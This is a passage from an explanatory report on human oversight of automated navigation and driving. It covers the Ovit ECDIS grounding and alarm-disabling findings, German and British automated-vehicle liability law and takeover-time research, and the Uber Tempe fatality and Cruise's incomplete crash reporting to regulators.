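In MAIB's simulation, the Ovit passed over a charted depth of 13 metres at 04:27, setting off a grounding alarm that would have been silent on the real ship. The ship stopped on the bank at 04:34. The chief officer thought the engines had failed and told the coastguard that there were about 10 metres of water under the keel. It took 19 minutes and a closer look at the chart to realise that the ship was aground. The tide lifted it off less than three hours after the grounding. Nobody was hurt, and only the ship's paint was damaged.

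MAIB concluded that the training had been ineffective, insufficient or both. The master had taken the type-specific course alongside junior officers and had been too embarrassed to ask questions. Inspections had not revealed the problem. In November 2012, a Maltese inspector noted that the ship's officers at the time lacked type-specific certificates. Ten days before the grounding, an inspector working under an oil industry scheme recorded that the officers had their ECDIS certificates, but did not notice that the alarm was silent. MAIB thought few inspectors had even a basic understanding of ECDIS, so it recommended giving them a list of questions to ask officers. It also wanted annual performance tests of the equipment.

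The manufacturer, Maris, changed its software so that crews could no longer switch off the voyage log. MAIB also asked Maris to make the safety contour more prominent and to ensure that the contour alarm worked as IMO required. A certification company had approved this model in 2009, even though a menu setting could disable a compulsory alarm.

### The same failures on other ships

Two years before the Ovit accident, the bulk carrier CSL Thames ran aground off Scotland with its audible alarm disconnected. *The use of ECDIS alarms*, published by the ship insurer West P&I, reports that the officers had taken the general course but no type-specific one, and that investigators blamed the missing course for their poor knowledge of the safety features. The Ovit's officers had taken both courses and made much the same mistakes, so the lack of type-specific training can't be the whole explanation.

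In December 2016 the bulk carrier Muros, which had the same model of Maris electronic chart system as the Ovit, ran onto a sandbank off Norfolk. MAIB (2017) found that the second officer had changed the route less than three hours earlier and checked it by eye on a small-scale chart. The officer ignored the warnings from the route check, and the master had not approved the new route.

MAIB and its Danish counterpart, DMAIB, later listed 15 groundings from 2008 to 2017 in which the use or configuration of ECDIS was a contributing factor. In seven of them, the alarm sound was off, muted or broken. They selected only accidents to which ECDIS had contributed, so the list doesn't show how common silent alarms are on other ships.

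### What investigators saw on 31 ships

To find out whether ordinary crews used ECDIS in the same way, the two agencies interviewed 155 users and observed voyages on 31 ships in European waters. According to MAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021), the fieldwork ran from February to July 2018, ending in the month of the last deadline for fitting the equipment. The study is the closest equivalent in shipping to EUROCONTROL's study of pilots and RAs, but the investigators did not calculate what share of officers follow the rules.

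Users agreed that seeing the ship's position continuously made navigation safer, and almost none of the masters whose ships had no paper charts wanted them back. The alarms were much less popular. DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, the full text of the joint study, describes officers who left alarm values unset, muted the sound or, where the menu did not allow muting, physically disabled the sounder. The heads of the two agencies wrote in DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS* that "most operators disabled the alarms or ignored alerts".

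The study also cites a 2019 survey by Shipowners, a marine insurer, about all alarms on the bridge. Forty-five percent of respondents, and 60 percent of third officers, agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them.

Disabling alarms is sometimes reasonable. In a marked channel, in good visibility and with a pilot on board, the crew are already looking out of the window, and constant alarms distract them. But several of the groundings happened at sea with one officer on watch, when false alarms are rarer and a real one matters more. The investigators found it hard to understand why officers disabled alarms there. Their interviews suggest a partial explanation. Some officers avoided changing settings in case they could not restore them, so an officer who had silenced an alarm in port might leave it off at sea.

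Many planners also skipped the route check because it produced so many minor warnings that a serious one was easy to miss. Some confused the safety contour with the safety depth, a separate setting that shows soundings shallower than a chosen value in bold type. On the Ovit's model, the safety depth also triggers the grounding alarm when the charted depth at the ship's position is less than that value.

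### Better training or better design?

The investigators blamed both the equipment and the courses. They argued that designers had automated what the technology could do without working out how officers and equipment should share the job in different waters. Manufacturers said they had involved seafarers in the design. The investigators also found that IMO had few ways to collect complaints from users and that its committees met too rarely to act on them quickly.

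The five-day general course was created when ships were switching from paper to electronic charts, and nearly all the officers who needed to switch have probably taken it. Most colleges still taught navigation on paper, and cadets got little simulator time because of the cost. By contrast, simulators have been a regular part of licensing American reactor operators since 1987. The best-informed users of electronic charts had taken thorough courses run by their employers, mainly cruise and tanker companies. This suggests that good training helps, but these companies may also have better equipment and procedures.

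Steve Clinch, then head of MAIB, argued in the Ovit report that training can only go so far while the equipment can still be used badly. The Ovit case supports this view, since the ship's officers had every relevant certificate. But manufacturers can't make every alarm impossible to switch off until there are fewer false alarms, because crews would have to put up with the constant noise in port that made them disable alarms in the first place.

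The investigators made no formal recommendations, and the responses differed on who should act. The Australian regulator's *Maritime Safety Awareness Bulletin* (AMSA, 2021) gave companies the primary role in ensuring that crews are properly trained. One ship operator had told the investigators that the lack of training was "systemic" and that the whole industry had to deal with it.

In McPherson's *ECDIS shortcomings outlined in key MAIB and DMAIB report*, David Appleton, a representative of the officers' union Nautilus, said that cadets spent weeks on traditional methods and then had a week of ECDIS "tagged on the end". He wanted to keep the traditional methods as a backup but change the balance between the two. He also doubted that type-specific training works well with so many manufacturers. In 2023 the Honourable Company of Master Mariners, a professional body, asked in *ECDIS challenges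 for the navigator* whether it was time to review both the differences between models and the training.

### New charts and fewer sounds

IMO has issued guidelines to make the symbols, terms and layout of navigation equipment more uniform. A revised chart display standard, introduced in 2017, reduced the number of alarms somewhat, although some older ECDIS units could not run it properly and owners had to replace them. ADMIRALTY (2026), the British chart publisher, describes the safety contour as the main automatic alarm that must sound while a ship follows its route. Less urgent alerts appear in yellow without a sound. This gives officers less reason to mute everything, but the contour alarm still depends on the value they enter.

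A new family of chart standards, S-100, could make that alarm more accurate. In the earlier example, ECDIS could use the detailed depth data included in S-100 to draw its own line at 13.35 metres instead of using the one at 20, and the false alarms in water 14 to 20 metres deep would disappear. Finland planned to publish its first S-100 charts and depth data on 17 September 2026, according to Moottori's *Ensimmäiset uusien standardien mukaiset digitaaliset navigointituotteet julkaistaan* (2026).

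Ships will take longer to benefit. In *Op-Ed* (June 2026), Mellor expects approved equipment around 2028. All newly installed ECDIS must support the new standard from 1 January 2029. Mariners have tried it in a simulator, and Mellor suggests using such trials to shape the training requirements. If IMO settles those requirements before the equipment is common, it will avoid repeating the rush to train officers that followed the 2012 rules. Better depth data alone would not have prevented the Ovit's grounding, because the ship's alarm made no sound.

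### Masters who are not on board

The IMO adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026 (IMO, 2026). It has applied since 1 July as a voluntary code for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). Under the code, a master can command a ship from a control centre on land and keeps overall responsibility for it, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. The master should be on board if anyone else is.

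Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* reports that everyone who manages an autonomous ship, on board or on land, should be able to interpret what the system shows, check its decisions and override it if necessary. The Ovit's officers could not interpret what a much simpler system showed, even though they were on the bridge and could see outside.

The code is less specific about how remote operators should learn these skills. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that national authorities "may" consider the existing training standards for seafarers when deciding what operators on land need. IMO expects a compulsory version to take effect on 1 January 2032. Until then, countries can set different requirements, as they did for type-specific ECDIS training.

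## Who is the driver? Automated vehicle law in Germany and Britain

Traffic law gives most of its duties to a driver, who has to watch the road, keep to the speed limit and stay sober. When a car drives itself for part of a journey, it isn't obvious who has these duties. If the car runs a red light while the person in the driving seat is answering email, a court has to decide whether that person was driving.

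Under a 2017 German law, the person at the wheel is still the driver but may look away from the road. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes further. It will free that person from prosecution for how the car drives and make a company answerable to the regulator instead, though most of the Act was not yet in force in late 2026.

Both laws must address the transition demand, a request by an automated vehicle that the person in the driving seat take back control. The German and British legislators wrote their rules when hardly any such cars were on the road, so they had little experience of how drivers would respond. In nuclear power, aviation and rail, by contrast, the decisive rules came after a serious accident.

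### Assistance and self-driving

SAE International, a standards body, classifies cars from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car can drive wherever a person could). The legal difficulty begins between Levels 2 and 3.

| Level | Who watches the road | What happens when the system reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, constantly | The driver has to step in, with or without a warning |
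| 3 | The system | The system asks the driver to take over |
| 4 | The system | The car brings itself to a safe stop |

However capable a Level 2 system is, it only assists, and the person using it is still legally the driver. Product names can obscure this. Tesla sold a system that the driver must supervise as "Full Self-Driving", and Salisbury (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* that the company has renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Regulations described in Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* will reserve certain marketing terms for authorised automated vehicles in Britain from 7 January 2027.

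At Level 3 the driver may do something else while the system drives, which older traffic law did not allow. A research paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament, concludes that such driving was unlawful, or at least legally doubtful, in Germany until recently. A change to the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on traffic rules, took effect for Germany in March 2016, and the national law followed on 21 June 2017.

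### A driver who may look away

The German law keeps the driver and changes the driver's duties. Anyone who switches on the system and uses it to control the car counts as the driver, even while not steering, according to the text of the Road Traffic Act in Haufe's *§§ 1*. That person may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over, and has to do so immediately in two situations:

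- The system issues a transition demand.
- The driver notices, or obviously should have noticed, that conditions no longer suit the system, for example because the car has left the motorway it was designed for.

"Immediately" means without culpable delay, and according to a Deutscher Bundestag paper, courts have to judge this case by case. The law also requires that the driver be able to override the system or switch it off at any time.

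*Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, explains who pays after a crash. The car's keeper (usually the owner) is liable for damage whether or not anyone was at fault, and a software failure is normally no excuse. The driver is also liable unless they can prove they took proper care. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, so they don't first have to find out whether a person or a computer was steering.

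The driver and the manufacturer need to know whether the driver or the system was in control, because that may decide which of them bears the cost. The law therefore requires the car to record its position and the time whenever control changes between driver and system, and whenever the system issues a transition demand.

### Technical supervision

Germany's 2021 law covers Level 4 vehicles that run without a driver inside an approved operating area. In the bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government said it wanted to bring such systems into regular operation.

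The law replaces the driver with a "technical supervision", which is an individual person despite its name. The supervisor works outside the vehicle and neither steers it nor watches it constantly. For example, a driverless bus may come up behind a broken-down lorry that it can pass only by crossing a solid line. The bus stops in the safest place it can find, turns on its hazard lights, sends the supervisor data about the situation and proposes a way round. The supervisor can then approve the manoeuvre.

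The bus must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. But the bus must always stop if the supervisor or a passenger switches off the driving function. It makes sense to give people the final say only over stopping, because the supervisor sees only what the vehicle sends and a wrong decision to stop usually does less harm than a wrong decision to go.

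A supervisor who carelessly approves a dangerous manoeuvre can be liable, but the injured person has to prove the carelessness, whereas the law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault. The keeper stays liable regardless of fault, must have the vehicle checked every day before it sets off, and must insure the supervisor as well. The law doubled the maximum compensation for injuries caused by automated driving, to €10 million. These rules protect the supervisor fairly well against claims for damages, but less well against criminal charges. A single named person who approved the last manoeuvre before a crash could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

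### The new roles in the British Act

A vehicle passes the British Act's test if it can travel "safely and legally" with nobody controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. The transport secretary can then authorise it, specifying where and in what conditions it may drive itself.

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer. This company has general responsibility for ensuring the vehicle continues to pass the test. It must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job. If the car does something that would be an offence if a human were driving, such as running a red light, the transport secretary can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Regulators can also fine the company or order it to put things right. They ignore what a driver might have been thinking when they decide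 whether the car broke the rules.

The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" while the system drives. A user-in-charge commits no offence through how the system drives, but remains the driver for other purposes and so must still be sober and hold a licence. The immunity also doesn't cover failing to pay tolls, walking away from a badly parked car, or tampering with the system to make it work where it isn't authorised. Someone who switches on the system when the car is obviously in a dangerous state commits a new offence, punishable by up to life imprisonment if someone dies.

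Vehicles that need no user-in-charge must have a licensed operator, which has to detect and respond to problems during the journey. This resembles the German technical supervision, but the British licence is designed for a company, so the company is responsible for the supervision even if one employee made a mistake.

Under the Act, a police officer can also direct an automated car to stop by any signal that its equipment could reasonably be expected to detect. If the car can't comply, it may issue a transition demand straight away and pass the instruction to the user-in-charge.

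The transport secretary must appoint inspectors to establish the causes of incidents without assigning blame. They can investigate incidents that only had the potential to cause damage, so they may find a problem before anyone is hurt. However, the inspectors are civil servants, and the minister who appoints them also authorises the vehicles. Spain's rail investigators were in a similar position and were criticised for lacking independence. But MAIB also belongs to the transport ministry and published blunt criticism of equipment and training, so how much freedom inspectors have in practice may matter more than which department they belong to.

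### One transition demand, second by second

Neither German nor British law specifies how many seconds a driver gets to take over. German law requires "sufficient" time, and British law requires a "transition period" long enough for the person to prepare and take control. UN Regulation 157 sets the number for automated lane-keeping systems, the type of Level 3 system on sale in Germany. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021).

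Suppose a car is driving itself at 95 km/h (26.4 metres a second), the top speed of the Mercedes-Benz system, while the driver watches a film on the car's screen. The car detects that it is nearing the end of the stretch where its system works, but the driver does not react.

| Time | Distance travelled | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 m | Issues the transition demand, stops the film and keeps driving |
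| 4 seconds at the latest | 106 m | Makes the warning stronger |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | 264 m | Starts braking to a stop and turns on the hazard lights |
| 16.6 seconds | 351 m | Comes to a stop, if it brakes as hard as the regulation normally allows |

The last row assumes a deceleration of 4 metres a second every second, so the total distance is:

d = 26.4 × 10 + 26.4² / (2 × 4) = 264 + 87 = 351 metres

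At 60 km/h the same sequence covers about 200 metres, and at 130 km/h about 525. If the point where the system will stop working is known in advance, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it. The driver can end the sequence at any time by taking over. If the car has a severe fault, it may begin braking to a stop without waiting ten seconds.

Ten seconds is far too long to wait when a hazard appears suddenly. The regulation sets the minimum gap to the vehicle ahead as the car's speed multiplied by a time, in a formula reproduced by Lexploria. At 60 km/h the time is 1.6 seconds, so the gap is about 27 metres. No one watching a film could take over in 1.6 seconds, so the car has to respond alone if the vehicle ahead brakes hard. The regulation requires the system to manage all situations while it is active, including failures, according to the text published by MarkLines.

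### Who is answerable at each moment

The table shows how the two laws apply to this sequence. The British column describes what will happen once the relevant parts of the Act are in force.

| Moment | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | The driver may look away, but is at fault if he or she misses an obvious reason to take over | The user-in-charge is immune, and the company answers to the regulator |
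| During the ten seconds | The driver must take over without culpable delay | The user-in-charge is still immune |
| After they expire | The driver is probably at fault | The immunity ends, unless the car fails to handle the situation safely |
| After the driver takes over | The driver answers as in any other car | The driver answers, except for the results of something the car did earlier |

The two countries' laws differ most during the ten seconds after the car demands that the driver take over. If the car hits a motorcyclist six seconds after the demand, a British user-in-charge has committed no driving offence, because the transition period hasn't ended. A German court would have to decide whether a driver who could have taken over after four seconds was at fault for waiting. The British rule is easier to apply because it depends on a time that a computer can record, but the German rule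 gives drivers more reason to hurry, which is useful only if they can take over both quickly and well.

After the ten seconds, a British user-in-charge loses the immunity, but prosecutors still have to prove an offence. The Act does not treat the car's behaviour as the user's own if the user did not cause it. If the user does not respond and the car fails to handle this safely, for example by speeding up instead of stopping, the immunity continues. Users who claim immunity must generally prove that they were in charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended, so they will depend on data from the car.

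The last row covers a handover that goes badly because of something the car did beforehand. In Britain, if the car has been driving much too close to a lorry and the driver takes over a second before a crash, the driver is immune as long as he or she then drives as well as a careful and competent person could in that situation. This is fairer than ICAO's old rule for controllers during an RA, under which responsibility could shift without the controller knowing.

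The discussion so far concerns fault and criminal offences. Compensation works similarly in both countries, because under a British Act of 2018 the insurer of an automated car normally pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

### How quickly and how well people take over

Ten seconds seems generous compared with most experimental results. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that takeover took about 2.7 seconds on average. People responded faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer if they were looking at something else or holding a device. Handheld devices are a weakness in Regulation 157, which requires the car to switch off a film on its own screen but cannot make it switch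 off a phone in the driver's hand.

Many of these studies used emergencies, which make people hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator at about 70 mph and let them take over when they felt ready. The drivers read a magazine in one condition and had nothing else to do in the other.

| Condition | Median time | Fastest | Slowest |
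|---|---|---|---|
| No other task | 4.6 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 25.8 seconds |
| Reading | 6.1 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 21.0 seconds |

The median driver took well under ten seconds, even when reading. The slowest drivers took longer than the 16.6 seconds in the example, by which time their car could have stopped on a motorway. They might have been quicker if they had known the car was about to stop. But a rule for everyone also has to work for slow drivers, and the median time does not show how they will cope.

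In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds to take control before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally reacted worse. This is an argument for the British approach of protecting the driver for the whole transition period, rather than relying on the driver's duty to act "immediately".

In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) studied how well people drive after taking over from an automated system. In their simulator, the system handed over either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. Drivers steered more steadily when they could predict the handover, but in both conditions they took around 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control. At 95 km/h, a car travels about a kilometre in that time. Both laws treat the person as fully in control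 from the moment of takeover, but this evidence suggests that the person may drive worse than usual for another half a minute.

All of these results come from simulators, where volunteers know that researchers are observing them and usually expect something to happen. A driver who gets a takeover demand after months without one may respond more slowly. Airline pilots practise responding to RAs, but neither the German nor the British law requires private drivers to practise a takeover before they use the system.

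No published study appears to have measured how often German drivers respond in time on real roads, and such a study would be hard to do. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste could not find out how many cars in Germany have a Level 3 system, because manufacturers sell it as an optional extra and don't publish the figures.

### What was in force in late 2026

Both German laws have been in force for years, but hardly anyone uses them. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Level 3 system in 2022, five years after the law that permitted it, and BMW followed in 2024 with a system that worked only up to 60 km/h. Each charged about €6,000. In early 2026 both companies announced that they were dropping these systems from their new models, citing high costs and low demand. No vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit in April 2026, although trials were under way in many cities.

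In Britain the Act became law on 20 May 2024, but ministers decide when most of it takes effect.

| Part of the Act | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on tampering with a vehicle's driving software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |
| Restrictions on marketing terms | Taking effect on 7 January 2027 |
| Authorisation, user-in-charge immunity, operator licences and inspectors | Not in force |

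The transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, which was still a draft in November 2026. Britain therefore has no users-in-charge yet, and nobody can claim the immunity. The government aims to have the whole system working by 2027, according to Highways News' *Government launches Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

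On 3 September 2026, Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began carrying paying passengers in London. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the companies used the older licences for private hire cars. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives. No company had completed even the first stage of the new permit process in London.

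### Objections to the German law

When the 2017 law was still a bill, the German consumer federation vzbv objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the bill defined neither a "timely" transition demand nor the "intended use" of a system, although a driver's liability could depend on both. The federation also wanted manufacturers to prevent improper use by technical means.

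Regulation 157 has since dealt with much of this for lane-keeping systems by setting a minimum of ten seconds and requiring the car to check that the driver is available. The duty to notice obvious problems without a demand is still vague. A driver who is allowed to read can't be sure what a court will consider obvious, and a cautious one will keep looking up, which removes much of the system's benefit.

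The Wissenschaftliche Dienste consider German liability law among the most modern for automated driving, but see a problem for insurers that have paid a victim and want to recover the money from the manufacturer. The insurer has to prove a software fault, often without full access to the data, and data protection law complicates that access. A new European directive on product liability should help, because it explicitly counts software as a product and makes it easier to prove a defect in very complex systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

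According to the studies and companies that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste reviewed, Level 3 has failed to spread mainly for lack of common international rules, since a manufacturer cannot recover its costs from sales in Germany alone. Vague duties and slow claims are therefore probably not the main reason.

### Objections to the British law

The main dispute in Britain is about how safe an automated car has to be. The Act requires principles designed to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. In June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed the minimum standard the Act allows, which is equivalence to careful and competent drivers (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). When an earlier government consulted on this standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it.

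Critics say that the standard is too low for machines that never get tired or drunk, and that nobody can say exactly what it means. The department replies that the standard is already above the average, which includes distracted and impaired drivers. It adds that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding more than a planned UN regulation on automated driving would delay the benefits. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the transport technology association ITS UK, supports the draft.

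The department's reply on the level of safety is persuasive, but its method of checking is open to doubt. It wants to test whether a car behaves as a careful driver would, for example by anticipating hazards, and assumes that cars which pass will make the roads safer. Boeing made a similar inference when it used test pilots' reactions to predict those of airline crews. The Act provides a check by requiring the transport secretary to assess every year how automated cars have performed on the road.

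The draft principles also leave out the handover to the user-in-charge, which the department intends to cover in other rules, because the Act's test concerns a car that is driving itself. But a car could drive very well and still hand over control badly, so Parliament will be voting on a safety standard that omits one of the most difficult parts of the system.

The Institute of the Motor Industry has a more practical complaint, that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair these cars and recalibrate their sensors (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*). In a debate on 25 November, the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that regulators will monitor the cars once they are on the road. However, monitoring might not reveal a badly adjusted camera until it has caused an incident.

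Others object to who makes the decisions. Transport for London (TfL) licenses the city's taxis, but the national government issues permits for driverless services, and TfL can only give or refuse consent. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee says it wants TfL to have the power to issue the permits itself, and doubts that safety results from American cities will hold on London's more complex streets. The transport writer Christian Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic, agrees that central government is setting the timetable. In *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026), he describes overtaking a test car that had stopped in the middle of a one-way street, apparently unable to tell whether a car that was parking was in its way.

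## Driverless cars in the United States: permits, crash reports and traffic tickets

A self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night when a test car operated by Uber hit her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Arizona had no process for reviewing the safety of such tests before they began.

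American law divides oversight of driverless cars between the federal government and the states, whereas Britain's new Act has a single national authority. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulates vehicles and can require a manufacturer to recall those with a dangerous defect, but it does not approve new models before they go on sale. The states license drivers and write the traffic rules, so each decides whether a car without a driver needs permission. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test and operate driverless cars, and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers. Cities do not issue permits for driverless cars.

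### Six seconds in Tempe

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The times in the table come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards a phone. |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, then at other moments as an unknown object and a cyclist. |
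| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but does not brake hard. |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer left. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The system did not brake hard 1.2 seconds before impact because Uber had designed it to make an emergency stop only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it left the response to the person in the driving seat. If it had braked hard then, the car would still have hit Herzberg, but at a little over 20 mph, assuming it was travelling at 42 mph, its brakes took a fifth of a second to take hold, and it then slowed by 7 metres per second every second. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive a collision at about 20 mph than at 39 mph.

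Uber had also switched off the emergency braking and collision warning that Volvo had built into the car, without fully replacing them. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the investigators found that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Vasquez was therefore the only safeguard left. Uber had previously put two people in each car but had cut this to one. A camera filmed the person in the driver's seat, but the company rarely checked the recordings.

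The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also criticised Arizona's oversight and noted that Herzberg, who had drugs in her blood, was crossing where she should not have. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars, began monitoring their attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available again.

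### Who was prosecuted

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another county to decide whether to charge the company. That county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). The case against Vasquez went back to the first office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

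The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Phone records showed that a television programme was streaming during the drive, although the defence said Vasquez had been looking at work messages on a different phone. The defence also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put only one person in the car.

Good evidence supports the defence's second point. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, point out that engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine attentively for long periods. They argue that such accidents are therefore foreseeable, which matters because American courts can hold a designer liable for foreseeable and preventable harm. This evidence does not excuse Vasquez, because streaming a programme is worse than letting one's attention drift. But Uber could have discovered the habit by watching its own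 recordings, and the only person convicted was the operator in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone, as with the driver at Santiago.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing, which were voluntary at the time, and to evaluate them. NHTSA's main response was a June 2021 order requiring companies to report crashes. The order gives NHTSA information only after a crash, and it relies on companies to report fully.

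### What Cruise told the authorities

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane. A driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), braked hard but ran over her and stopped. The car was programmed to pull over after a collision, which is usually the right thing to do. But its sensors had not registered that she was underneath, and nobody was on board to stop the car. It dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over, reaching 7 mph.

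The Nissan driver fled, and early news reports blamed only the Cruise car. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated the company's response, found that Cruise's leaders became "fixated" on correcting this. Its report, published by Cruise (2024), reconstructs the following hours:

- At 12:16 a.m. the press team drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. The team did not yet know this was false.
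- At 3:45 a.m. a director told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had moved again.
- At 6:28 a.m. staff received a link to a 45-second video from nine cameras. One of the nine pictures showed the dragging.
- During the day, Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA, the DMV and others. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then, including some of those who gave the briefings.

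Cruise planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself", expecting officials to ask about anything they noticed. In three of the meetings, however, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging.

The California DMV (2023) gave a harsher account in its suspension order. It wrote that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. It got the full video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video the DMV had seen.

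NHTSA did get the full video on 3 October, before Cruise filed its first written report. But Cruise left the dragging out of that report, although the form included a request to describe events after the crash. Cruise also left it out of a second report on 11 October, and first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise is unlikely to have sent NHTSA the video if it was trying to hide the dragging. But Quinn Emanuel had not interviewed any of the regulators, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

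Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. This may be compatible with the conclusion of the investigation Cruise had paid for, because an intent to influence an investigation is broader than an intent to hide something. Still, Cruise admitted to considerably more than that investigation had found.

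### Full disclosure as a condition of the permit

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), it did so because the cars were unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information and created an unreasonable risk to the public through its omissions.

The regulations already allowed suspension on both grounds. In its own case against Cruise, the CPUC interpreted them as requiring companies to fully disclose any incident that might call the safety of their service into question. A company can therefore lose its permission to operate for omitting information, regardless of its lawyers' views on intent. This is strict but reasonable, because the best evidence here was in the company's own recordings, whereas police can question the driver after an ordinary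 crash.

| Date | Authority | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of both driverless permits |
| June 2024 | CPUC | Fine of $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Civil penalty of $1.5 million and two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Criminal fine of $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The CPUC fined Cruise the legal maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*. NHTSA did not publish a calculation for its penalty, but Cruise had left the two incomplete reports uncorrected for 31 and 23 days, which at the current maximum of $27,874 a day comes to just over $1.5 million.

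The fines add up to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a GM subsidiary. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxi business, citing the cost and growing competition. The prosecution agreement runs until November 2027. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* says the employees identified as responsible had left the company, but announces no charges against them.

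NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required Cruise to report every 90 days on how many cars it ran and how far they drove in each ZIP code, on important software updates, and on traffic violations, including unticketed ones. This information would be useful for any driverless fleet, but NHTSA obtained it through a settlement with one company.

Before the crash, San Francisco had objected to a decision by the CPUC, whose powers over driverless cars overlap with the DMV's. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to charge for rides across the city at any hour, although the city had asked for safety requirements first. After the suspension, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated the demand that the CPUC reverse its decision.

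### What triggers a federal crash report

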